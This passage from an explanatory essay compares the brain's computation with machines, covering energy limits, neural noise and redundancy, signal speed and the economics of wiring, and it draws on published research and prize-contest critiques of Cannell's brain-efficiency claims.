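| Moving 100,000 ions at 0.1 electronvolts each | 10,000 | 540,000 |

Carlsmith cites the figures of 512 erasures and 3,000 transistors for real digital multipliers. If each transistor has to use a full electronvolt, a digital multiplier uses about a third as much energy as Cannell's ideal synapse. If erasures can approach the Landauer limit, it uses about a thousandth as much. Cannell's minimum energy for multiplication is therefore correct only if his minimum for a reliable switch is also correct.

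It also depends on 8-bit precision. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Distinguishing the 32 values of a 5-bit number takes about 1,000 ions, 1/64 as many as 8 bits would take. He grants that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones use most of the energy.

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, opened a contest for the best technical criticism. One commenter doubted that a synapse could be within even a factor of a thousand of perfect efficiency, because some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each spike across it and the cell then has to pump thousands of ions back out. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, which takes many molecules. He may be right about what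 a synapse does, but we can't tell that from how much energy it uses.

The argument about wires held up worst under criticism. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had acknowledged that light and superconducting wires can carry signals with little loss, but dismissed both as impractical inside a chip. DaemonicSigil answered that this is a claim about engineering, and that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

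*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes 2023) showed that even ordinary metal wires could carry signals with far less energy than they use in chips. Chips put about 500 millivolts on their wires because transistors need roughly that much to switch reliably, but the wires could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose roughly a million times more than the wires require. Avoiding this loss would take billions of tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch. Byrnes believes several designs are physically sound but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

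Cannell was encouraged that his tiles predicted about the same losses as real chips have. But Byrnes got a similar number, about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) per bit per millimetre, from the ordinary formula for charging a wire to half a volt. A commenter on his post traced the tiles to papers that use them to calculate the energy needed to copy a switch's output to several neighbours in the densest possible chip. For long wires, those papers also use the ordinary formula.

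Commercial coaxial cable is also a counterexample to Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. One of the comments in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) calculates the losses in 100 metres of it. If you put in 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest turns to heat. The signal that arrives could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's figure.

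Cannell replied to Byrnes that he regretted the word "fundamental". He described his figure instead as a trade-off between energy and size, since a coaxial cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip. He still thought it significant that myelinated axons and chip wires use similar amounts of energy to move a bit a given distance, despite being made of such different materials. In a comment on DaemonicSigil's post, he also agreed that he should speak of limits "for conventional computation".

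Gietelink Oldenziel gave prizes to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and two others. He called himself a layman and rewarded new arguments, whether or not they were right. He had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view, and had even given a talk on it, but came to think the tile model was "likely invalid". His verdict alone is weak evidence against the model, but the coaxial cable is a counterexample that is hard to dispute.

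### The same energy, compared with different work

Levy and Calvert estimated that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the ideal energy per bit. Cannell's factor is only ten, yet the two accounts nearly agree about the energy itself. Levy and Calvert allotted 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex. Divided among Lennie's 19 billion cortical neurons, this would let each neuron erase about 1.8 billion bits per second at the Landauer limit. By Lennie's figures, each neuron receives about 2,800 spikes per second. If each spike triggers an 8-bit multiplication at Cannell's minimum energy, the neuron needs the energy of about 1.5 billion such erasures per second.

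By Cannell's standard, these multiplications waste almost no energy. For the same energy use, a gap of 10^8 corresponds to only about 18 useful bits per neuron per second. The two results differ so much because Cannell counts every multiplication at a neuron's synapses, while Levy and Calvert count only the information that the neuron's computation yields. Cannell also finds a close match partly because his ideal device works like a synapse, by moving large numbers of ions across a voltage.

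Parts of living cells can get much closer to the limit than neurons do on Levy and Calvert's measure. Wolpert told Carlsmith about a paper he had co-written, which found that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, use only about two orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's bound. A rough calculation gives an even smaller gap. A ribosome adds one of 20 kinds of amino acid at a time, and specifying which one takes 4.3 bits, for which the minimum energy is about 3 kT. The cell uses the energy of about four ATP molecules, or 100 kT, per amino acid, which is some 33 times the minimum.

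A ribosome handles a few molecules at a time, within nanometres. A neuron has to send its signal over millimetres or more and make it large enough to stand out from random noise. Kaplan notes that boosting a signal above the noise always produces waste heat. So we can't infer from ribosomes that evolution brought neurons equally close to the thermodynamic limits. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, though he says he doesn't know.

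### Why the gap doesn't give the number of operations

Suppose a machine sums the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, performing each of its 999 additions at the Landauer limit. The machine is nearly perfect thermodynamically, but it could have found the sum in three operations by adding 1 and 1,000, multiplying the result by 1,000 and halving the product.

Even if Cannell were right about every synapse, the brain might likewise perform a thousand times more multiplications than its tasks require. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in a trained artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and nobody knows how many could be removed from a brain. It is equally possible that neurons use 10^8 times the ideal energy while running algorithms that no engineer could improve.

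The energy gap matters for the electricity bill, though perhaps less than one would expect from the argument over it. A machine that matched the brain while using a thousand times its power would draw 20 kilowatts, and a commenter in the prize discussion estimated that the electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage.

The Landauer limit applies to machines too, but the V100 graphics processor uses about a billion times that much energy for each FLOP. Closing the gap would reduce the energy each operation uses but not the number of operations, so the saving factor in operations is 1. Getting below the limit with reversible computing would add operations, because the machine would have to run its calculations backwards to clear its memory.

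## Noisy parts and the cost of redundancy

Synapses in the cortex fail to pass on a spike half the time or more, while a chip's switches almost never fail. The usual way to get reliable results from unreliable parts is redundancy, which means using several parts to do the work of one perfect part. Noise may therefore have made the brain perform more operations, although scarce energy mostly had the opposite effect. If the brain uses redundancy on a large scale, a machine with reliable parts could leave out the extra copies and all their operations.

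### Where the noise comes from

Neural noise starts with single molecules. The channels in a neuron's membrane are proteins that open and close at random as heat jostles them, and the voltage only changes how likely each one is to be open. If a patch of membrane has 100 channels that are each open half the time, 50 will be open at any moment, give or take 5, which is a fluctuation of 10%. With 10,000 channels, 5,000 will be open, give or take 50, which is only 1%. Channel noise therefore matters most where there are few channels, as in the thinnest fibres.

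Synapses add more noise. An axon's ending stores neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles, and an arriving spike only makes it more likely that a vesicle will empty into the gap. The probability of release at synapses between large pyramidal cells, a common type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, is about 50% in slices of tissue kept in a dish and an estimated 10% in a living brain (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*). Vesicles also sometimes empty without a spike.

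These random events make the timing of spikes vary. According to *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, random synaptic input causes most of the variation, and ion channels cause the second most. But *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that channels caused about half of the precision neurons lost when researchers added background noise.

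Some of the variability researchers record in neurons may not be noise. A neuron in the cortex of a living animal often responds differently each time the animal sees the same thing, but cortical neurons in a dish respond very reliably to a current injected into the cell body. The variation in the animal could come from unreliable synapses or from signals the experimenter can't see, such as input from other parts of the brain.

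Nobody can record every input to a patch of living cortex, so Nolte and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the state of the whole circuit and resumed the simulation from it twice, with different random numbers for the channels and synapses. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs.

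Both the noise, mainly from synapses, and the network's response to it contributed to this divergence. When the researchers removed all randomness and added a single spike to one neuron, the network amplified the disturbance and the runs still diverged, though more slowly. When they kept the randomness but fed each neuron a recording of its earlier input, so that no disturbance could spread, the voltages still diverged rapidly but ended up less far apart.

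Yet when input arrived from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, the simulated circuit could produce the same spikes in every run to within about a millisecond. Most neurons' spike counts also varied much less during spontaneous activity than they would if firing were purely random. So a cortical circuit may be quite reliable when it receives input, and some of what looks like noise in an animal may be information from elsewhere. However, this evidence depends on how closely the model resembles real tissue.

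### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a circuit could compute reliably even if every part sometimes failed. In his simplest method, three copies of a machine do the same calculation, and another part outputs the answer that at least two of them give.

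Suppose each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. The total is

3e² − 2e³.

For e = 0.01, this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so voting reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 3,400.

But the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it also goes wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, which is no better than using a single copy. Voting still helps in a long calculation because it stops errors from piling up. If a signal passes through 100 parts in a row and each flips it 1% of the time, it comes out wrong 43% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. If the copies fail independently, using three copies and a vote at every step keeps the error near 1.03% for a chain of any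 length.

Von Neumann showed that this works only if the part that counts the votes fails less than one time in six. At higher rates, repeated voting makes any signal random. He also found a way to protect any circuit by voting, but it needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time and roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the calculation. A calculation with 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 parts.

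His more practical method replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires are active and as no if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a failure. The method also replaces each logical part with N copies, and each copy takes one wire from each incoming bundle.

Errors in the incoming bundles can add up, so the signal needs restoring after each step. One way is to add a layer of units that each take three wires picked at random from the bundle and output the majority value. If 10% of the wires are wrong before this layer, about 2.8% are wrong after it, provided the units themselves don't fail. Without the random picking, wires that share an error would keep reinforcing it.

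Von Neumann calculated how often a bundle would fail at a single step if each part failed 0.5% of the time:

| Wires in each bundle | Probability of failure per step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 |

The editor of a modern edition recalculated these probabilities and got somewhat higher values that fall just as steeply. Adding about 7,000 wires to each bundle makes failure a million times rarer, so a circuit that performs a million times as many steps needs only moderately thicker bundles.

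Von Neumann then tried the method on the brain. He assumed 10^13 basic parts, to allow for synapses as well as neurons, with each part acting 10 times a second and the brain making no more than one serious error in 10,000 years. This requires 28,000 wires in each bundle, or 23,000 after he allowed for most of the parts being copies. Accepting an error every six months lowers the number only to 19,000.

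If this described the brain, nearly all of its computation would serve to compensate for noise. Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 23,000 leaves about 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what a V100 can do.

Von Neumann doubted that the brain works this way, although he noted that nerves are bundles of fibres and that some groups of neurons might well restore signals. Neurons often seem to convey a quantity by their firing rate, whereas his bundles convey only yes or no. The brain also seems to need far fewer sequential steps than a computer for a comparable problem, and a single neuron sometimes controls a whole reflex. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that every neuron always fails with the same probability, whatever its inputs and history.

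The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Von Neumann's bundles stop working when their parts fail more than 1.07% of the time. Synapses that fail 50% or 90% of the time are far outside that limit, so the brain must get its reliability another way, and 23,000 can't be its redundancy factor.

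### How much redundancy a circuit needs

Later mathematicians made von Neumann's argument rigorous. As Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) summarise the result in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, a circuit of N perfect parts can be replaced by one with noisy parts if the number of parts grows by a factor proportional to log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable error probability. If δ is one in a thousand, increasing N from a billion to a billion billion raises this factor by only 75%.

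Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* that some functions need this logarithmic factor of redundancy. One is parity, or whether an odd number of inputs are on. A single wrong input changes the answer, so the circuit has to protect every input.

*On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that for most functions a constant redundancy factor is enough, however large the circuit. "Most" here means most of all possible logical functions, and the great majority of those have no pattern useful to an animal. The theorem therefore doesn't give a redundancy factor for the brain, but it does show that a circuit doesn't need a large one just because the circuit is large.

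How much noise a circuit can tolerate also depends on how many inputs each part has. Von Neumann's calculation for the brain used parts with two inputs, but a cortical neuron has thousands. For circuits in which each part sends its output to only one other part, Tan and colleagues list the error rates up to which researchers have found reliable designs. The last two rows below apply a formula from their list to votes with more inputs.

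| Type of part | Reliable designs exist below this error rate |
|---|---|
| Two inputs | 8.9% |
| Two inputs, with a third signal value to flag errors | 16.7% |
| Majority vote of 3 inputs | 16.7% |
| Majority vote of 101 inputs | 44% |
| Majority vote of 10,001 inputs | 49% |

A part with 10,001 inputs can be wrong almost half the time and still be useful, because the next vote cancels out nearly all the errors. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) shows that reliable computation with k inputs per part is impossible if the error rate is above (1 − 1/√k)/2, which is 49.5% for 10,000 inputs.

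So very noisy neurons can support reliable computation, but they still need copies of each value. A majority vote corrects errors only if its inputs are all supposed to carry the same value. A machine could drop 99% of a neuron's 10,000 inputs if they consist of 100 values with 100 copies of each, but it may have to keep them all if they are 10,000 different values.

### Averaging over a pool of neurons

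Suppose n neurons all convey the same quantity through their firing rates, each with its own random noise. When another neuron adds up their signals, the combined signal is n times as large as one neuron's, but the noise is only √n times as large because the random errors partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √n, which is tenfold for 100 neurons.

But neurons that share inputs also share some of their noise. If the noise of each pair has a correlation of r, the variance of the total is larger than for independent neurons by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Barta and Kostal use the same factor to calculate how much the combined spike count of their simulated network varies. The signal-to-noise ratio then improves by

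√( n / (1 + (n − 1)r) ).

For 100 neurons and a correlation of 0.1, this is √(100/10.9), or about 3.0. Adding more neurons hardly helps, since the improvement can never exceed 1/√r, which is about 3.2. Ten neurons give 2.3, so an animal with a pool of 100 would use ten times as much energy to reach 3.0. A large pool is worthwhile only if the correlations are very low. At 0.01, for example, 100 neurons improve the ratio about sevenfold.

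Shared noise does less harm if it affects neurons in a different pattern from the signal. Suppose one neuron fires more when a light gets brighter and another fires less, while random input raises or lowers both rates equally. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the shared noise and keeps the information about the light. We therefore need to know more than a pool's size and average correlation to work out how much it improves the signal.

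Michael Shadlen and William Newsome argued in 1998 that the cortex represents quantities by the firing rates of groups of 50 to 100 neurons. They based this mainly on a model of how neurons add up their inputs. Other models simply assume as much redundancy as they need. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, for instance, treats noise from individual spikes as negligible because redundant neurons average it out. This assumption can make a model easier to analyse, but it isn't evidence of how many redundant neurons the brain has.

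Some small nervous systems evidently do important work without using a hundred neurons for each job, even though neurons are noisy. Carlsmith describes a group of about 30 neurons in crabs and their relatives that produces the rhythms for muscles in the stomach. In locusts, a single neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to carry out multiplication, addition and a logarithm with its dendrites and cell body. The cortex may still need larger pools of neurons if its neurons are noisier or its tasks require more precision.

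The little information that people's behaviour conveys does not by itself show that the brain is redundant, because a few bits can take a lot of computation to produce. Markus Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, told Carlsmith that various human movements convey about 10 to 40 bits per second. In the same second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses. But Carlsmith also mentions a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to factor.

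### Why the brain might need its noise and its copies

Synapses may fail because failure saves energy. Levy and Baxter argued in 2002 that it can do so with little loss of information. By Lennie's figures, a cortical neuron receives about 2,800 spikes per second and sends out about one every six seconds. It can pass on only a small part of what reaches it, so it can miss many of the arriving spikes without losing much information. Lennie's energy budget assumes that half of the synapses fail. If all of them worked, a spike would use about one and a half times as much energy.

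On this view, the brain doesn't need extra neurons to make up for failing synapses, because the failures do little harm. A machine with perfect synapses would then have few redundant neurons to remove.

Noise can also make weak signals detectable, an effect called stochastic resonance. Without noise, a neuron that fires when its input reaches 1 never responds to a signal that switches between 0 and 0.8. With some noise added, it fires more often when the signal is at 0.8 than at 0, and a pool of such neurons can recover the signal quite well. This is useful for cells that can only fire or stay silent. A computer can pass on the number 0.8 directly, so it needs neither the noise nor the pool.

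Other uses of noise would carry over to machines. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, suggest that noise helps the brain explore new possibilities, and that using few neurons at a time reduces overfitting, in which a learner memorises its examples and misses the general pattern. Many programs that learn by trial and error explore by choosing some actions at random, and programmers often reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training. A brain gets its randomness from its unreliable parts without extra work, while a computer has to use operations to generate it.

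Feng and Du go further and claim that the brain's abilities arise because of its noise and irregularity. The examples don't support that claim. Randomness can help a learner even if some noisy synapses aren't useful, and the brain could have much more noise than is optimal.

Some neuroscientists also think that the brain represents uncertainty by sampling. When a shape in the dark could be a dog or a bush, activity might switch between the two interpretations and spend more time on the likelier one. If so, variation between neurons or from moment to moment carries information about uncertainty. A machine that replaced 100 such neurons with their average would lose that information unless it calculated the uncertainty separately.

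Finally, neurons that look like copies may not be copies. Two cells that respond in the same way to moving stripes could respond differently to faces, and no experiment can test every possible stimulus. Activity across many neurons often varies in only a few ways while an animal does a simple task, but the same neurons may carry more separate signals during a harder one. Real copies could also do something other than average out noise, such as protect the brain when cells die. A machine needs protection from damage too, but it can keep a backup on disk and perform no operations on it until something breaks.

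### What reliable parts would save

Carlsmith's main estimate counts every spike arrival and makes no deduction for redundancy, so any real saving here would lower it.

Synapses that connect the same two neurons are the clearest candidates for removal. The simulated cortex that Nolte and colleagues used has about 8 million connections between pairs of neurons and 36 million synapses, an average of 4.5 synapses per connection. A spike from the first neuron reaches all of them. If each synapse releases neurotransmitter 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does is about 38%, and if each releases it half the time, the chance is 96%. A machine could replace the group with one reliable connection of the same total strength, which would need 4.5 times fewer operations. This assumes that the synapses' positions on the dendrites don't matter. The average of 4.5 also comes from a small patch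 of rat cortex, and long-range connections in humans may be different.

Alternatively, a machine could keep the unreliable synapses and skip the arrivals that have no effect. With release probabilities of 10% to 50%, this would cut the number of arrivals it processes by a factor of 2 to 10. Choosing which ones to skip takes some operations, so the real saving would be smaller. One can't multiply this factor by 4.5, because both savings come from removing the same surplus arrivals.

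Removing whole neurons could save more, depending on how pools are connected. Suppose a pool of 100 neurons sends one value to another pool of 100, and each neuron fires 0.16 to 1 times per second. A machine could replace each pool with a single unit and update the connection between them ten times a second, using one operation per update.

| How the pools are connected | Synapses | Spike arrivals per second | Saving factor |
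|---|---|---|---|
| Each receiving neuron has input from one sender | 100 | 16 to 100 | 1.6 to 10 |
| Each receiving neuron has input from all 100 senders | 10,000 | 1,600 to 10,000 | 160 to 1,000 |

The top row resembles von Neumann's bundles. The saving there is small because the neurons fire so rarely that even a hundred of them send few spikes. If the machine had to update its connection a hundred times a second, all the factors would be a tenth as large, and in the top row it would save nothing at best. In the bottom row, each copy in one pool connects to every copy in the next, so pools could in principle matter a great deal.

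A factor of 100 for the whole brain would require 99% of its operations to be surplus. Nobody has shown that the brain is that repetitive, and sampling, energy-saving failures and differences between similar neurons all suggest less duplication.

If the noise is useful and the apparent copies carry different information, the saving factor for noise is 1, meaning no saving. If most of the synapses between the same two neurons are interchangeable, the factor is about 4.5, and some duplication of whole neurons could raise it to around 10. A factor of 2 to 5 seems the best guess, which would lower an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to 2–5 × 10^14.

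## Slow signals and the space taken by wiring

Computer chips are more reliable and much faster than neurons. A neuron's channels and ions take about a millisecond to produce a spike, and a one-gigahertz processor completes a million cycles in that time.

Spikes also travel slowly. On a bare axon, each stretch of membrane has to reach its threshold before it can set off the next, and the speed grows only with the square root of the fibre's diameter. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) uses a speed of about 1 metre per second for a fibre one micrometre thick. A fibre of 0.3 micrometres would carry spikes at about half that speed. Myelin lets the signal jump between gaps in the insulation, and the speed then grows in proportion to diameter, by about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. The thickest fibres in the body, at around 20 micrometres,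 therefore reach about 100 metres per second, which is two million times slower than light in an optical fibre.

### The 100-step argument

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to rule out many theories of how the brain works. A person can recognise an object and decide what to do about it in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond. At 5 milliseconds per step, only 100 consecutive steps fit into half a second. A theory must be wrong if it needs thousands of consecutive steps for such a decision, as many computer programs would.

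Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, added the limits that the brain has about 10^11 neurons and that each connects to fewer others than the square root of that number. These limits rule out some methods that would be fast enough. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives the example of detecting straight lines, which a network could do in one step if it had a separate unit for every pair of points on the retina. But more than a million cells carry the retina's output, and a million points make about 5 × 10^11 pairs, nearly six times the number of neurons in the brain.

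The figure of 100 is rough. The retina takes tens of milliseconds to turn light into neural activity, which leaves less time for a visual decision. On the other hand, neurons don't work in synchronized steps, so feedback between neighbours can begin to alter their responses while input is still arriving.

The argument limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, but not how much it computes. At Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second, each of the 100 steps would contain between 5 × 10^10 and 5 × 10^12 arrivals. The argument also applies only to quick decisions, since someone who thinks about a problem for ten minutes has time for 120,000 steps.

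### What a fast machine gains

A fast machine can reuse one circuit where the brain needs many. The visual cortex has separate neurons to detect edges in each part of the visual field. Suppose there are a million positions to check and each check takes 100 operations. A brain needs a million detectors, all working at once, while a machine can apply a single detector to each position in turn, though it still performs 100 million operations.

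A machine can share one wire among many neurons. An axon carries only one neuron's spikes, which Lennie estimates average one every six seconds in the cortex. If each spike were sent as a 35-bit code identifying the neuron that fired, a wire carrying a billion bits per second could carry the spikes of about 180 million neurons, and around a hundred such wires could carry the output of the whole cortex. The machine would still have to compute each spike's effect at some 17,500 synapses.

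A faster machine can need fewer operations when each result helps to decide what to do next. A program that looks four moves ahead in a game with 30 possible moves each turn faces 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. A parallel machine could evaluate them all at once. A sequential program can abandon a line of play as soon as it finds an opponent's reply that makes that line worse than one it has already examined. If it always tries the best moves first, it needs only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 evaluations, about 450 times fewer. But it has to do many of them one after another, which takes far more than 100 steps.

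The saving is often much smaller. Calculating all the running totals of 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 additions in 1,023 steps. A method that starts by adding the numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, takes about 20 steps and about 2,000 additions, so keeping within the brain's limit on steps only doubles the work.

Perception probably resembles the running totals more than the game. Artificial networks that recognise images usually have between about ten and a couple of hundred layers, even though computers could run much longer chains of calculations. This is weak evidence, because engineers chose these designs partly to suit hardware that works best in parallel. For arithmetic or planning, a long sequential program can be vastly more efficient than the brain's method. But if such tasks took up a tenth of the brain's operations, removing them entirely would reduce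 the total by a factor of only 1.1.

### Why neurons can't all connect to each other

If each of N neurons connected to every other, the network would need about N² synapses. Wen and Chklovskii put the volume of a synapse at a fraction of a cubic micrometre. At a tenth of a cubic micrometre each, the synapses of 10^10 neurons would fill 10 cubic metres. A cube of that volume is more than two metres across, and thin axons would take seconds to carry a signal through it.

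The need to keep delays short limits how many neurons can be fully connected. Wen and Chklovskii assume that a local circuit can tolerate a delay of at most about a millisecond, roughly the length of a spike. This limits a fully connected group to about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex that runs from the surface to the white matter. They count two neurons as connected if their fibres pass close enough to form a synapse, though only 10% to 30% of these possible synapses exist.

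In their alternative, each neuron connects densely to its neighbours and sends a single long, myelinated axon to another part of the brain. N fibres of length L and diameter D take up a volume of about NLD². If they fill a brain of width L, then L³ = NLD², which gives

L = D√N.

Speed is proportional to D, so the delay, L divided by speed, is proportional to √N and doesn't depend on D, because making every fibre twice as thick doubles both the speed and the distance. The estimates below ignore the space that local circuits need, and are reliable only to within a factor of about ten.

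| Neocortex | Delay with full connection | Delay with one long fibre per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 10^7 neurons | 50 milliseconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Human, 10^10 neurons | Several seconds | 20 milliseconds |

A brain can still speed up a few fibres if the rest stay slow. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, many fibres that join the two hemispheres have similar diameters in different species, and only a few get much thicker in larger brains. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) reports that in people, the axons connecting nearby areas are thinner than those in long connections. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* concludes that long-distance delays must grow with brain size because most fibres don't thicken in proportion to the brain. Some slow fibres may be useful,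 for instance if a circuit needs a signal to arrive late, but a computer can delay a signal by storing it.

Wen and Chklovskii think that delays also explain why brains separate white matter from grey. Long fibres running through a local circuit would push its neurons apart, so signals between them would take longer. Thickening the local axons can't make up the lost time, because most of them have no myelin. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%.

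### How much of grey matter should be wire

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, worked out the best thickness for local wires. They left out cell bodies and blood vessels and divided the remaining tissue into wire (axons and dendrites) and everything else (mainly synapses and glia).

Take a cube of tissue of width x that contains a fixed volume c of non-wire. The wire then fills x³ − c. Its volume is also proportional to its length times the square of its diameter d, and its length is proportional to x. So

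d² ∝ (x³ − c) / x.

The delay t is distance divided by speed, and speed is proportional to √d, so t ∝ x/√d. Raising this to the fourth power and substituting for d² gives

t⁴ ∝ x⁵ / (x³ − c).

The signal delay is smallest when 5(x³ − c) = 3x³, where x³ is the volume of the tissue and c is the volume not taken up by wire. Wire then fills three fifths of the tissue. Thinner wires would increase the delay by slowing the signals, and thicker ones would increase it by making the signals travel farther.

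Chklovskii and Stevens (1999), in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, had already found that the number of synapses per neuron is highest at the same fraction, when wire takes up about 60% of the cortex. Wires have to be longer in a larger piece of tissue, and also thicker to keep the delays the same. Past 60%, the extra wire takes up more room than the extra tissue provides. If the cortex is at this limit and forming a memory adds synapses, the brain has to remove others or accept slower signals.

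To test the prediction, Chklovskii and colleagues examined 12 samples of mouse tissue under an electron microscope. Wire filled 59% of the samples from visual cortex, 62% of those from a cortical area for smell and 54% of those from the hippocampus. The average of 58.5% is not statistically different from the predicted 60%.

The match depends partly on leaving out cell bodies and blood vessels. Counting them as non-wire lowers the wire fraction to 50%, and counting them as wire raises it to 66%. By the formula above, a cortex that was 40% or 80% wire would also have delays only 3% to 5% longer than the minimum, so delays alone would create only weak selection for 60%. Chklovskii and colleagues grant that evolution may have optimised something else and reached this fraction as a side effect.

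### How white matter grows with the brain

A larger brain needs more long-distance fibres, and each must be longer. Suppose the number of fibres is proportional to the volume of grey matter, G, and their average length is proportional to the brain's width, or G^(1/3). If the fibres' thickness stays the same, the volume of white matter grows as G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3). Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, predicted a slightly smaller exponent, because larger brains have a thicker cortex and therefore less surface for their volume. Across the 59 species they compared, the ratio of white to grey matter ranges from under 0.1 to about 0.8.

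Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, found that across 45 species, the volume of white matter in the neocortex scales as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.28. A neocortex with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 19 times as much white matter. The exponent for the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, was only 1.13, so the increase depends on how a structure is connected.

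How much the cortex grows as it gains neurons also depends on the kind of animal. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* compares rodents with primates. With ten times as many neurons, the cortex is about 45 times larger in rodents but only about 9 times larger in primates, whose neurons mostly stay small. According to Scientific American, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms if it scaled like a rodent's.

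*White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no single law relates white to grey matter across mammals, and that white matter "is not optimized for wiring minimization". It finds that the equation that predicts how much the cortex folds also predicts the ratio of grey to white matter. Within primates, *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* still reports that white matter outgrows grey matter, based on 14 species. So wiring takes up a larger share of bigger brains, but that doesn't show that evolution made the wiring as short as possible.

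Measurements of single axons don't support that idea either. Neuroscientists who reconstructed whole axons in the cortex found them significantly longer than the shortest branching paths that could have made the same connections. Longer wires can be worthwhile if they make communication more direct. Edward Bullmore of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that "you can't simply minimize wiring". He and his collaborators tested 29 people and found the best working memory in those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly.

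### Artificial networks with a wiring cost

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, tested what happens when an artificial network has to trade short wires against good performance. They gave each unit a fixed position and trained the network to minimise

L = E + ηC.

Here E is the network's error on its task, C is its wiring cost and η sets how much C counts. C is the sum, over all connections, of the connection's length times the size of its weight.

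Their main networks had 131 units placed at random around a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible connections between them. The tasks were to recognise hand gestures, handwritten digits and human activities such as walking and falling. The networks trained with a wiring cost were more accurate than those trained without one, across four types of network and three methods of rewiring during training.

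The benefit depended on keeping the cost moderate. When Zhang and colleagues raised η from 10^-5 to 10^-2 for one type of network on the activity task, accuracy could rise at first, then levelled off and finally fell. The networks were also most modular near the best accuracy, meaning that more of their connections stayed within separate groups of units. In one example, the network formed four modules, and removing just one could almost abolish its ability to recognise some activities.

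They then gave the units the positions of 279 neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose wiring neuroscientists have fully mapped. The network had as many connections as the worm, 2,194, but training determined where they went. The connections' lengths were closest to the worm's when the penalty on wiring was moderate, and the network also performed well at that setting. The lengths differed clearly from the worm's when the penalty was low, and they diverged again when it was high. The researchers found the same pattern with the 177 central neurons of a sea squirt larva.

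This fits the idea that the worm's nervous system trades short wiring against other needs. But the researchers adjusted η over a wide range and compared only the distribution of lengths, so a fairly good match at some value of η is not very surprising. The networks also learned a task that worms don't face, recognising human activities.

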